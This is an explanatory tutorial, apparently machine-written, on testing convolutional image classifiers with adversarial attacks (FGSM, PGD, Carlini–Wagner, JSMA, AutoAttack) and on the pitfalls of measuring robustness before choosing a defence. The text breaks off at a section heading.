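# Using adversarial tests of convolutional networks to choose a defence: input preprocessing, feature squeezing and adversarial training

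## Adversarial examples, convolutional networks and the purpose of testing

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a machine-learning model misclassify it. In the best-known case, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, changed the pixel values in a photograph of a panda by amounts too small to see. GoogLeNet, a convolutional network that classifies photographs, then labelled it a gibbon with high confidence. The survey *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reprints the picture.

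Image classifiers are often used where somebody would profit from a mistake. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, give the examples of a filter for indecent pictures and an ad-blocker. They doubt that real attackers have much financial reason to fool self-driving cars, a common example in the literature. Anyone who has to protect such a network first attacks it to learn how weak it is, then chooses a defence. Attacking the undefended network can reveal a weakness, but it doesn't show that a particular defence will hold, since a real attacker can study the defence and design a new attack around it.

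### From pixels to class scores

A digital image is an array of numbers. In the usual 8-bit encoding, a grey pixel has one value between 0 and 255 and a colour pixel has three, for red, green and blue, so a colour image 32 pixels square is an array of 3,072 numbers. Software commonly divides the values by 255 to scale them from 0 to 1.

A convolutional network turns those numbers into class scores layer by layer. The first layer holds a set of filters, each a small grid of weights, say 5 by 5. The network lays a filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each pixel value by the weight on top of it and adds up the products. It repeats this across the image to get one sum for every position. The filter uses the same 25 weights everywhere, whereas a unit connected to every pixel of a 100 by 100 grey image would need 10,000. A filter with positive weights on the left and negative weights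 on the right gives a large sum wherever a bright area borders a dark area to its right. The network typically sets negative sums to zero, and pooling layers keep only the largest or average value of each small neighbourhood. Later layers apply filters to the output of earlier ones, so their values depend on increasingly wide areas of the image.

The last layer computes one weighted sum per class, called the class score or logit. The network predicts the class with the highest score. The softmax function converts the scores z into probabilities: pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

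Training uses a loss, which measures how wrong the network is on a given image. Classifiers usually use the cross-entropy loss, −log p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the correct class. This loss is 0.11 when p = 0.9 and 2.30 when p = 0.1. The training program computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, which is the rate at which the loss changes as each weight changes, and moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

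An attacker can use the same calculus but hold the weights fixed and take the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. The result has one entry for each pixel value. The sign of an entry shows whether raising that value raises or lowers the loss, and its size shows how fast the loss changes. If the entry for some pixel is 0.5, raising the pixel by 0.01 raises the loss by about 0.005. This estimate holds only for small changes, because the gradient changes as the image changes. Backpropagation, the routine that trains the network, computes all 3,072 entries together.

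### Budgets, threat models and two kinds of accuracy

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) defines an adversarial example for an image x with true label y as an altered image x′ that is a small distance from x and that the network does not classify as y. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants the network to give one particular wrong answer.

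Three norms are commonly used to measure how small a change to an image is. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each pixel value. The L0 norm is the number of pixel values changed. These norms can rank the same two changes in opposite orders. Changing one value of a 32 by 32 colour image from 0 to 1 gives 1 on all three norms. Changing all 3,072 values by 0.031 gives an L∞ norm of 0.031, but an L2 norm of about 1.7 and an L0 norm of 3,072.

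The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change the attacker may make in the stated norm. Many published tests use ε = 8/255 in the L∞ norm, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. Each value can then change by at most about 0.031, which is 8 steps on the scale from 0 to 255. On that scale, a value of 120 may become anything from 112 to 128, while a value of 3 can fall only to 0, the minimum. A budget can be interpreted only if its pixel scale is given. For example, Goodfellow and colleagues quote an ε of 0.007 for their panda image, which corresponds to the smallest step of an 8-bit image after GoogLeNet's conversion of pixels to real numbers. On the scale from 0 to 1, that step is about 0.004.

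The norm and the budget are part of the threat model, which specifies what the attacker wants, knows and may change. Carlini and colleagues treat the threat model as part of the defence, because without one no experiment could contradict the claim that the defence works. They concede that norm budgets match real threats poorly. Someone trying to get a picture past a filter, for example, has no reason to keep within 8/255. They argue that such budgets are still worth using because a network that fails against small, well-defined changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic ones too. However, a network that withstands the small changes may still fail against realistic ones.

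Attacks differ in how much the attacker knows about the network. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the network, including its weights. In a black-box attack, the attacker has only the network's outputs, or a substitute network to practise on. Attacks also differ in whether they account for the defence. A static attack ignores it, while an adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of it. An attacker who has every weight of the network may still run a static attack, if the perturbation ignores a filter that the defender has put in front. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, counts adaptive attacks as part of the white-box category in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, so a reader who sees "white-box" in a published result has to check whether the attacker also knew about the defence. Carlini and colleagues hold that the attacker always should. They appeal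 to Kerckhoffs' principle, the rule in cryptography that a system must stay secure when everything about it except a replaceable key is public.

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a network classifies correctly, and robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. If a network classifies 940 of 1,000 images correctly, and still classifies 310 of them correctly after the attack, its clean accuracy is 94% and its robust accuracy is 31%. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) illustrates why a buyer needs both figures by comparing two hypothetical classifiers. The one that is more accurate on ordinary inputs loses its lead as the attack grows stronger.

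Robust accuracy is harder to measure reliably than clean accuracy, which can be estimated from a few thousand images. To know the true robust accuracy, a tester would have to find the worst permitted change to every image, which is usually computationally infeasible. The published number is therefore only the accuracy under one attack, and a better attack can lower it. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) warns that the number depends heavily on how the tester configures the attack. It also warns of gradient masking, where a defence makes gradients useless to the attack without removing the adversarial examples.

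### A score over 100 pixels

A simple example shows how changes too small to see can alter a classifier's answer. The score is a weighted sum of 100 pixel values, with every weight either +0.1 or −0.1. A positive score means "cat" and a negative one means "dog". The gradient of the score with respect to a pixel is that pixel's weight.

At ε = 8/255, or 0.0314, an attacker who wants a lower score reduces each pixel with a positive weight by 0.0314 and raises each pixel with a negative weight by the same amount. Each change lowers the score by 0.1 × 0.0314 = 0.00314, so all 100 together lower it by 0.314. An image that scored 0.2 and was classified as a cat now scores −0.114 and is classified as a dog.

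If a coin toss instead decides whether each pixel goes up or down by 0.0314, the contributions are as large as before, but their signs are random and most of them cancel. The shift has an average of zero and a standard deviation of √100 × 0.00314, or about 0.031. To change the classification of the same image from cat to dog, the shift would have to be more than six standard deviations from its average. The chance that all 100 signs match the attacker's is one in 2¹⁰⁰.

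Goodfellow and colleagues give the general rule that, with the budget per pixel fixed at ε, n pixels and weights of average size m, the chosen perturbation shifts the score by εmn. If the weights are all of size m, random-sign noise shifts the score with a standard deviation of εm√n. The chosen perturbation's shift is therefore √n times that standard deviation, which is 10 times for 100 pixels, about 55 times for the 3,072 values of a small colour image and nearly 390 times for a colour photograph 224 pixels square.

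The main reason to test with attacks is that they can find failures that random trials would probably miss. Carlini and colleagues point out that a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing a system that fails once in a billion cases. An attacker deliberately searches for the failing case. The argument also applies to testers who expect no attacker but want to know how badly the system could behave under unforeseen conditions. If a determined search finds no failures, they are unlikely to turn up by chance.

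A real network is more complicated than the weighted sum in the example, and researchers dispute how far the example explains a real network's weakness. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are vulnerable primarily because they behave almost linearly near a given image. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested that premise. Many networks are made up of linear pieces, and if the argument were right, an image and its adversarial counterpart would lie on the same piece. They did not, and the network's output changed slope more often along the direction of the attack than along a random one. The 100-pixel score still illustrates how small aligned changes accumulate, but it is doubtful as a full account of deep networks. Wiyatno and colleagues called the cause an open question in 2019, and theoretical work on it continues, including a study of convolutional networks,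 *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

### How the problem came to light

People were deliberately fooling classifiers before deep networks were widely used. Biggio and Roli trace the research to 2004, when two groups showed that a few well-chosen changes to an email's wording could get it past a linear spam filter and leave it readable.

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for the smallest change to an image, measured by Euclidean length, that would make a network give it a label of their choosing, while keeping all pixel values between 0 and 1. They succeeded on every image they tried, in every network they studied, and called the altered images "adversarial examples". This was the discovery of such examples in image networks. AlexNet, an early convolutional network for photographs, labelled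 a series of unrelated pictures as ostriches once they had been altered. On handwritten digits, the researchers compared their changes with random noise. Changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to 0%, both for a linear classifier and for a small network without convolutions. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, about sixteen times larger, left the digits hardly readable to a person, but accuracy was still 51%.

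Their other finding, which matters more for black-box attacks, was that adversarial examples made for one network often fooled another with a different design or different training data. Examples built against a network with two hidden layers of 200 units caused a 20.3% error rate in one with layers of 100 units, while somewhat larger random noise caused no errors in that second network. An attacker without access to the target can therefore develop adversarial examples on a substitute network.

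The 2013 search for adversarial examples was slow. A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues replaced it with the fast gradient sign method, which needs only a single gradient computation. The method caused a convolutional network to misclassify 87.15% of altered images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour pictures. Its speed made routine testing possible and made it practical to train networks on adversarial examples.

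### Three kinds of defence and the need for a second attack

Input preprocessing transforms every image before it reaches the network, for example by compressing or smoothing it, to try to destroy the perturbation. The network can stay as it is.

Feature squeezing uses a squeezer, a transformation that reduces the detail of an input, for example by rounding colours to fewer bits. The defender compares the network's outputs for the original input and the squeezed copy, and treats a large difference as a sign of attack.

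Adversarial training changes the network by generating adversarial examples against it as it learns and training it to label them correctly.

Choosing a defence is one step in a cycle. The tester attacks the undefended network, identifies which image features the successful perturbations exploit, picks a defence and attacks the defended network. Biggio and Roli urge designers to go through this cycle before they deploy a system. They use spam as an example of what happens otherwise, because spammers and filter makers each learned of the other's move only after it had done damage. In 2005 spammers began to put their text inside images. Filter makers added software to read that text, and spammers then added noise to the images so that the software could not read it.

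The 100-pixel score shows why the second attack has to be a new one. Suppose a defence effectively replaces the weights with another set, again all ±0.1 but with signs unrelated to the old ones. If a tester reruns the adversarial images saved from the first round, they now act like random noise. The typical shift drops from 0.314 to about 0.031, which looks like a tenfold improvement. But an attacker who reads off the new signs immediately gets a shift of 0.314 again, so the score is as vulnerable as before.

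Researchers have made this mistake many times. Tramèr and colleagues circumvented thirteen published defences, although nearly all had already undergone some adaptive evaluation, and *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still describes the field as a cycle in which researchers propose defences and adaptive attacks then break them. *VCR-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for video classifiers, identifies preprocessing and randomness as two of the things that can make a defence look stronger than it is under attacks that ignore it. Carlini and colleagues consider surviving such attacks necessary but very far from sufficient.

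*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one that the attacker builds after the defender has completely specified the defence. If the defender then changes any part of the defence in response to the result, the old attack no longer counts as adaptive, and the tester has to design a new one against the changed defence.

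## Setting up the test and running the attacks

Before running any attack, the tester writes down the threat model, because every later result depends on it. The threat model includes the norm, the budget ε with its pixel scale, what the attacker knows, and how many queries (images sent to the network for an answer) the attacker may make. If the weights are public, the entry might read "L∞ norm, ε = 8/255 on pixels scaled from 0 to 1, full access to the weights, unlimited queries." If the same network sits behind a web service, the attacker might see only class scores and have 5,000 queries per image. At the other extreme, the attacker in *Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025) builds the perturbation on a substitute network without querying the target.

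The budget should be based on measurement where the application allows it. Fink, Fernandez Adiego and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment*, tested a convolutional network at CERN that classifies signals instead of images. As a crystal in the Large Hadron Collider rotates, two monitors record beam losses, and the network classifies stretches of the recording to help operators find the angle at which the crystal steers stray particles into an absorber. After examining the noise in ordinary recordings, the researchers allowed each monitor's signal to change by 0.10 of its standard deviation through fluctuations common to both monitors, and by another 0.02 through its own noise. Image testers cannot measure how much a forger would alter an image in this way, so they mostly use customary budgets such as 8/255, which at least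 make their results comparable.

### Pixel scale and the deployed pipeline

An attack program applies ε on the scale of the input it receives. In TensorFlow, a common machine-learning library, some networks rescale pixel values internally, while others need the user to call a separate function first. MobileNet, a small network for photographs, needs the separate function, which converts the range 0 to 255 into −1 to 1. If a tester rescales the image before the attack and enters ε = 1, meaning one step of an 8-bit image, the attack may change every value by 1 on a scale only 2 wide. Awad and colleagues point out that this has the effect of ε = 128, enough to turn a mid-grey pixel black or white. They avoided this error by building the rescaling into every network that lacked it. The accuracy of their adversarially trained MobileNet then fell from 59.99% on clean images to 44.05% under attack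 at a true ε of 1/255.

Setting the limit on pixel changes too low makes a network look invulnerable. If the pixels run from 0 to 255 and the tester enters 0.031, each value can move by only about a thirtieth of a step, and rounding the image to 8 bits removes the change. Normalisation can cause a milder version of this mistake. Many pipelines subtract a mean from each colour channel and divide by a standard deviation, typically 0.229 for red in photographs, so a change of 0.031 in the original pixel becomes 0.137 at the network's input. A tester who applies the 0.031 limit after normalisation therefore makes it too strict. The tester can catch all of these mistakes by saving a few adversarial images as ordinary files, loading them through the deployed software, and checking the largest pixel difference and the label.

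The same check applies to every other step an image goes through before it reaches the network, such as decoding, cropping and resizing. Fink and colleagues measured what goes wrong when a tester leaves such steps out. CERN's software takes each stretch of signal, subtracts its mean, divides by its standard deviation and adds zeros at the front until the length is 630. A standard attack on the network's input does not account for these steps. It may alter the added zeros, which are always zero in use. It may also produce an input with a nonzero mean, which no real signal could produce after normalisation.

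The team ran the same attack, PGD, under several configurations. For each, they compared the robust accuracy reported by the attack library with the figure they got after passing every altered signal through the real pipeline. Robust accuracy here is the share of test signals whose predicted class the attack failed to change. The two figures differed by 9 to 23 percentage points when the attack left out either the normalisation or the padding. In ART, one of the two libraries they used, an attack that kept the normalisation fixed at the original signal's values gave 77.7% by the library's count and 86.8% in the pipeline. An attack that could alter the padding gave 71.6% and 91.9% respectively. In Foolbox, the other library, an attack that ignored both steps and used a single limit for both monitors gave 9.5% by the library's count and 76.7% in the pipeline.

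So the printed figures made the network look weaker than it was, and the checked figures, 86.8% and 91.9%, made it look stronger. When the researchers put the whole pipeline inside the attack, ART brought robust accuracy down to 83.8%. The earlier attacks had missed real failures because they made changes that the pipeline erases or forbids. Throwing out invalid examples afterwards doesn't find those failures, so the attack has to compute its gradients through the pipeline from the start. Even then, 83.8% is only an upper bound on robust accuracy.

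### How many images to attack

Attacks are slow, so testers often run them on a sample. If the network still classifies a share p of n randomly chosen images correctly under attack, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). At 50% robust accuracy, this gives ±10 points for 100 images, ±3 for 1,000 and ±1 for 10,000. With 100 images, a tester can't tell whether a defence has raised robust accuracy from 50% to 55% or had no effect. Recent papers use samples of a thousand or more. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) attacks 1,024 images, for a margin of about 3 points. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) uses the same random quarter of the test images for every network. For CIFAR-10, that is 2,500 of the 10,000 test images, for a margin of about 2 points.

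Keeping the selection fixed also lets the tester compare results image by image. Suppose that, with a defence, the network correctly classifies 80 of 1,000 attacked images that it previously got wrong, but misclassifies 30 that it previously got right. Accuracy under attack rises by 5 points, with a margin of error of about ±2 points. If the tester drew a new set of 1,000 images for the second run, the margin would be about ±4.4 points, only slightly smaller than the gain.

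Repeating an attack with new random numbers does not replace testing on more images. Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026), in *Evasion Attacks*, attacked a small convolutional network for handwritten digits from five random starting points and got robust accuracies between 32.36% and 32.54%. These results differ by less than 0.2 percentage points, while the margin of error from testing on only 10,000 digits is ±0.9 points. Neither figure includes the error from using a weak attack, which always makes the network look more robust than it is.

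The tester also has to choose which images to count in the denominator. In the earlier example, 310 of 1,000 images survived, or 31%. Some papers attack only the images that the network already classifies correctly, 940 in that example, which would give 33%. Either denominator is defensible, but a comparison has to use the same one throughout.

### FGSM and PGD

The fast gradient sign method, FGSM, makes a single move. The program computes the gradient of the loss L with respect to the image x with true label y, keeps only the sign of each entry and changes every pixel value by the full budget in that direction:

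x′ = clip(x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y)))

Here "clip" sets any value outside the valid range, such as 0 to 1, to the nearest end of that range. FGSM needs one forward pass to obtain the scores and one backward pass to obtain the gradient, so running it on a whole test set takes little more time than ordinary classification. Failing this test shows that the network is weak, but passing it shows very little, because FGSM uses the gradient at the original image for the entire step to the edge of the budget. Where the loss curves, this moves some pixels in the wrong direction.

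Projected gradient descent, PGD, takes many small steps and computes a new gradient at each:

x₀ = clip(x + u), with every entry of u drawn at random between −ε and ε

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)))

The step size is α, and the projection Π brings the image back inside the budget and the valid pixel range. In the L∞ norm, it works on each pixel value separately. With ε = 8, a pixel of 120 on the scale from 0 to 255 must stay between 112 and 128. If the random start puts it at 125 and the gradient stays positive, steps of α = 2 move it to 127 and then to 129, which the projection lowers to 128. If the gradient then turns negative, the next step moves the pixel back to 126. FGSM cannot make this correction because it takes only one step.

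The step size and number of steps have to be chosen together to fit the budget, ε. A pixel that starts at one edge of the allowed range must travel 2ε to reach the other. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* uses 20 steps of 0.25ε, a total of 5ε, so pixels can change direction and still cross the range. Awad and colleagues start from the unaltered image with a step size of ε divided by the number of steps, so a pixel reaches the edge only if its gradient never changes sign. Hummel and colleagues used 20 steps of 0.01 at every budget up to 0.30, for a total travel of 0.20. At ε = 0.30, only the third of the pixels that started above +0.10 could reach the upper edge. This limit hardly affected the result, because accuracy had already dropped to 0.41%. At ε = 0.15, in the middle of their range, 32.47% of the digits survived, and longer travel might well have found more failures.

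PGD can get stuck at a local maximum of the loss that depends on its starting point, so testers run it again from new random points. An image counts as robust only if the network still classifies it correctly after every restart. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* uses three restarts. To check that the attack has converged, the tester plots the average loss against the step number. The curve should rise and then flatten, and doubling the number of steps should barely change robust accuracy.

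The step at which the model first fails on each image is also worth recording. In the same study, which used small pictures of clothing, the standard model mostly failed at the first step. A network adversarially trained at ε = 0.1 failed early on some images and withstood many steps on others. One trained at ε = 0.2 withstood all 20 steps on many images. The paper presents this measure as a better guide than the loss curve because the two trained networks had similar final losses, 0.388 and 0.440, but robust accuracies almost 60 points apart. That comparison is flawed because the losses come from attacks at ε = 0.1 and the accuracies from attacks at ε = 0.2. At ε = 0.1 the two networks had robust accuracies of 73% and 75%, so similar losses are unsurprising.

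PGD mainly misses failures that the gradient doesn't lead to. This can happen by accident. Suppose a network with four classes gives an image scores of 8, 5, 4 and 2, the first for the correct class. The softmax probability of that class is 0.93, and the cross-entropy loss has a usable gradient. Multiplying the network's last layer by ten changes the scores to 80, 50, 40 and 20. The network still gives every image the same label, and every adversarial example still works. But the probability of the correct class now differs from 1 by less than a trillionth. Single-precision arithmetic, with about seven digits, rounds it to exactly 1, and the gradient almost vanishes. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes this kind of rounding error as a basic cause of overestimated robustness. It cites a remedy that divides the scores by the gap between the top two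 before computing the loss.

### Carlini–Wagner and JSMA

FGSM and PGD take a budget and look for a failure within it. The attack that Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner published in 2017 looks for the smallest change that causes a failure, usually in the L2 norm. The program minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c · g(x + δ), where g(x′) = max(z_y(x′) − max_{k≠y} z_k(x′), −κ)

The first term is the squared length of the perturbation δ. In the second, z_y is the score of the correct class, and the inner maximum is the highest score among the other classes. g is positive while the network classifies the image correctly, and reducing it brings the image closer to an error. The constant κ sets how far the wrong class's score should exceed the correct one's, and setting it to 0 gives the smallest perturbation. To keep pixels between 0 and 1, the program writes each one as (tanh w + 1)/2 and adjusts w, which can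 take any value.

If c is too small, the program keeps the perturbation short but never causes a misclassification, and if c is too large, it causes one with a larger perturbation than necessary. The program therefore repeats the minimisation for several values of c, raising c after a failure and lowering it after a success, and keeps the shortest successful perturbation.

The attack measures a distance for every image, so the tester can see how close the network was to an error as well as whether it made one. Because g uses the scores directly, rounding probabilities to 1 doesn't stop the attack. However, the attack is slow and sensitive to its settings. If the search ends too early, the reported distance is too long and the network looks stronger than it is. A short L2 distance also does not determine the L∞ distance. The attack is still used, for example alongside AutoAttack in *Understanding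 Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025).

The Jacobian-based saliency map attack, JSMA, dates from 2016 and suits a threat model in which the attacker may change only a few pixel values but may change them completely. That is the L0 norm, and a sticker or a speck of dirt on the lens comes closer to it than to a faint change everywhere. JSMA is targeted. For a target class t, the program computes the derivative of every class score with respect to every pixel value and gives pixel i the saliency

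S(i) = ∂z_t/∂xᵢ × |Σ_{j≠t} ∂z_j/∂xᵢ|

if the first factor is positive and the sum is negative, and 0 otherwise. A pixel scores high only if brightening it raises the target class and lowers the rest. With derivatives of +0.3 for the target and −0.4 for the others together, the saliency is 0.12. With +0.5 and +0.1 it is 0, because brightening that pixel would help the competing classes too. The program raises the best pixel to its maximum, recomputes all the derivatives and continues until the network gives the target label or the permitted number of pixels runs out. The usual version scores pixels in pairs.

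A map of the pixels JSMA chooses shows where the network is vulnerable, which helps with later analysis. JSMA is less reliable as a measure of robustness, because it never reverses a change and so may use more pixels than necessary. It also scales badly, because the number of pairs of values rises from 4.7 million in a 32 by 32 colour image to more than 11 billion in a 224 by 224 one. A newer attack called σ-zero is the better choice for measuring robustness in the L0 norm, as the comparison of attacks below shows.

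### AutoAttack

By 2019, Wiyatno and colleagues had listed 29 attacks, most with settings that a tester could get wrong. In *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) combined four attacks with fixed settings into a set called AutoAttack. According to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026), AutoAttack is now the standard tool of RobustBench, the main public ranking of robust networks.

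Two of the four are versions of PGD with automatic step sizes, called APGD. They begin with large steps. At fixed checkpoints the program looks at whether the loss has kept rising, and if progress has stalled, it halves the step size and resumes from the best image so far. The first version uses the cross-entropy loss, for 100 iterations. The second uses the difference of logits ratio, or DLR. For a true class y and a target class t, this loss is

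−(z_y − z_t) / (z₍₁₎ − (z₍₃₎ + z₍₄₎)/2)

where z₍₁₎, z₍₃₎ and z₍₄₎ are the highest, third-highest and fourth-highest scores. With scores of 8, 5, 4 and 2 and the second class as target, it equals −3/5, or −0.6. With 80, 50, 40 and 20 it is still −0.6, so the attack keeps a usable gradient where cross-entropy loses it. The program runs this version against nine target classes, which covers every wrong answer on a ten-class problem. The formula needs at least four classes, so it would not work unchanged on a network with three, such as CERN's.

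The third part, FAB, is a minimum-distance attack. It approximates the boundary between two classes by a flat surface, moves to the nearest point on that surface while staying close to the original image, and repeats. Like the DLR attack, it targets nine classes, with 100 iterations for each.

Square Attack, the fourth part, uses no gradients at all. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, designed it for an attacker who sees only the class scores. For the L∞ norm it works like this:

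1. Start from the image with a random pattern of stripes at the edge of the budget.
2. Pick a random square in the image and set each colour channel inside it to the original value plus ε or minus ε, again at random.
3. Query the network and compute the margin, z_y minus the highest other score.
4. Keep the square if the margin has fallen, and otherwise undo it.
5. Repeat until the margin is negative or the queries run out.

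The squares start large and shrink on a fixed schedule, as *Evaluation of Four Black-box Adversarial Attacks and Some Query-efficient Improvement Analysis* (2022) describes. AutoAttack allows 5,000 queries. Square Attack uses no gradients, so a defence cannot stop it by spoiling them. This also makes it a useful diagnostic. An attacker with full access should do at least as well as one who sees only scores, so if Square Attack breaks images that PGD leaves intact, either the PGD attack has a fault or the network masks gradients. Random search is inefficient, so a gradient attack may still succeed where Square Attack fails after 5,000 queries.

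AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if it survives all four of its attacks. Croce and Hein note that two attacks can produce the same robust accuracy yet succeed on different images. If two attacks each leave 60 of 100 images correctly classified, but only 45 images survive both, robust accuracy against the pair is 45%.

The full set of attacks takes a long time to run, so authors shorten it. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* leaves out FAB, which was ineffective against its networks, and cuts the iterations from 100 to 40. It notes that the attack misses some borderline images as a result. On the same images, a shortened run gives a robust accuracy equal to or higher than that of the full run, so readers should allow for this when comparing the paper's figures with RobustBench's.

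### Accuracy against ε

The tester usually needs to measure robust accuracy at a series of budgets from zero upwards, because a single budget gives only one point on the curve. One example is the handwritten-digit network of Hummel and colleagues, where the budgets are L∞ on pixels scaled from 0 to 1. These budgets are much larger than 8/255, as is usual for digits, where strokes are nearly white on a nearly black background.

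| ε | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under PGD | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.6% | 98.6% | 0 |
| 0.02 | 97.7% | 97.6% | 0.1 |
| 0.05 | 95.0% | 93.9% | 1.1 |
| 0.10 | 84.6% | 75.1% | 9.5 |
| 0.15 | 60.2% | 32.5% | 27.7 |
| 0.20 | 27.9% | 6.0% | 21.9 |
| 0.30 | 1.7% | 0.4% | 1.3 |

The curve must start at clean accuracy when ε = 0. It should never rise as ε grows, because a larger budget includes every perturbation that a smaller one allows. It should also eventually reach zero. With a budget of 1, the attacker can replace the digit with any picture, so a curve that levels off at 20% points to a broken attack or to gradient masking. The results in the table meet these conditions. They also show that the choice of attack matters most at intermediate budgets. The two attacks differ by almost 28 points at ε = 0.15, but by less than 1.5 points at 0.02 and 0.30. A tester who ran only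 FGSM at 0.15 would have reported nearly double the robust accuracy found with the other attack.

The ranking of models can also reverse as ε increases. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* reports accuracy for a standard model and two adversarially trained networks, one trained at ε = 0.1 and the other at ε = 0.2. Without an attack, the standard model is best, with 91.6% against 86.0% and 84.4%. At ε = 0.1 it drops to zero, while the other two score 73.0% and 75.3%. At ε = 0.2 those two score 8.4% and 68.2%. A test at ε = 0.1 alone would have made the two adversarially trained networks look about equally good.

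For the CERN network, the curve helps show how far to trust the threat model. Fink and colleagues report 93.9% clean accuracy, 87.2% at half their estimated noise limit, 79.4% at the limit and 39.2% at double the limit. Robust accuracy therefore changes little if the real noise is somewhat below the estimate, but falls by about half if the real noise is double the estimate.

Minimum-distance attacks such as Carlini–Wagner and FAB search for the smallest perturbation that makes the network misclassify each image, so one run gives robust accuracy at every ε. Robust accuracy is the share of all test images that the network classified correctly and for which the smallest successful perturbation found is larger than ε. With FGSM or PGD, the tester has to run the attack again for each ε.

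### Comparing attacks and their implementations

In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) made the most systematic comparison of attacks. They ran 102 implementations of 20 attacks on nine networks and allowed each implementation 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. To score an attack, they pooled the smallest successful perturbation found by any attack for each image, drew the accuracy curve for this pool, and measured how close the single attack's curve came to it. A score of 100% means the attack matched the pool throughout.

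Targeted APGD scored highest in the L∞ norm, with 97.6% on CIFAR-10 and 99.2% on ImageNet. FGSM ran about 80 times faster but scored 62.9% on CIFAR-10. An L∞ version of Carlini–Wagner scored 62.5% and was the slowest of the five best and five worst attacks. DDN led in the L2 norm, and σ-zero led in L0 with 98.4% and 99.8%. No attack reached 100% in any setting, so Cinà and colleagues recommend combining several. The best attacks tended to normalise the gradient and reduce their step size as they ran.

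The same attack could perform very differently in different libraries. In the L1 norm, which adds up the absolute changes to all pixel values, APGD scored 90.9% in its original code and about 26% in ART. ART's version used five random starts by default instead of one, and used up its allowed passes before trying smaller budgets. On ImageNet in L∞, APGD scored 39.1% in the original code, which used cross-entropy by default, and 97% in another library, AdvLib, which used DLR. Cinà and colleagues also found programming errors that made some attacks crash. More recently, Fink and colleagues ran PGD with identical settings on the correctly modelled CERN pipeline and got 79.4% with Foolbox and 83.8% with ART.

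A tester can detect a badly broken attack implementation by removing the limit on ε, as Cinà and colleagues did. Without the limit, nearly every good attack succeeded on 98 to 100% of images. One implementation in Foolbox succeeded on only 38% of CIFAR-10 images, which suggests a fault in the attack rather than strong networks.

These rankings hold for attackers with full access to the network. Awad and colleagues found a different order for attackers who must work on a substitute network. They tested MIG, an attack that averages gradients over a series of images that brighten from black to the original picture. With full access to an adversarially trained DenseNet121, MIG was weaker than 20-step PGD. At ε = 5/255, the network kept 16.6% accuracy under MIG, measured on a smaller sample of images, and 8.1% under PGD. But MIG's perturbations transferred to other networks better than PGD's.

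The choice of substitute made a greater difference. At ε = 16/255, adversarially trained targets averaged 48.1% accuracy on examples built on standard substitutes and 13.2% on examples built on adversarially trained ones. For standard targets, the figures were 32.9% and 26.6%. A black-box test that used only standard substitutes would therefore have overstated the robustness of the adversarially trained targets by about 35 points. Attribution maps suggest a reason, which is that adversarially trained networks seem to rely more on whole parts of an object. Other networks also use those parts, so perturbations that disrupt them would fool many networks.

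AutoAttack can also fail badly if a defence changes what counts as an error. Yu and colleagues examined networks with dummy classes, which have two outputs for each original class, one real and one dummy. Training pushes ordinary images towards the real output and adversarial examples towards the dummy output of the same class. When the network predicts a dummy class, the software converts it to the matching real class, so "dummy cat" becomes "cat".

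Suppose a picture of a cat starts with scores of 7 for cat, 1 for dummy cat and 3 for dog. A standard attack aims to push the cat score below the highest other score, and the easiest way is to raise the dummy cat score. It might end with 2 for cat, 5 for dummy cat and 4 for dog. The attack's margin is then 2 − 5 = −3, which clearly counts as a success by its own measure. But the software reports dummy cat as "cat", so the image is counted as robust, even though raising the dog score by just over 1 more would have caused a real error.

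DAWA, the attack that Yu and colleagues propose, changes the goal so that both cat outputs must fall below some other class:

max(z_y, z_{y+K}) − max_{i∉{y, y+K}} zᵢ < 0

DAWA's loss is a weighted sum of one term that lowers the real output and one that lowers the dummy. The weight on the real output is 1/(1 + exp(−c(z_y − z_{y+K}))), where c is a constant that the tester sets, so whichever output is higher gets more weight. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, the best-known defence of this type had a clean accuracy of 88.81% and an accuracy of 58.61% under AutoAttack. DAWA reduced this to 32.01% with 100 iterations and 29.52% with 1,000, and it needed only three iterations to get below AutoAttack's figure. The accuracy of two related defences dropped from 50.18% to 39.83% and from 57.18% to 31.32%.

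When Yu and colleagues varied c, the attack was stronger with a moderate value, which lowers both cat scores together, than with a very large one, which puts all the weight on the higher score. Including the whole pipeline, with its translation step, ensures that the attack aims at a real error, but here the tester also needed a loss that suited the defence.

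## Finding which image features the network relies on

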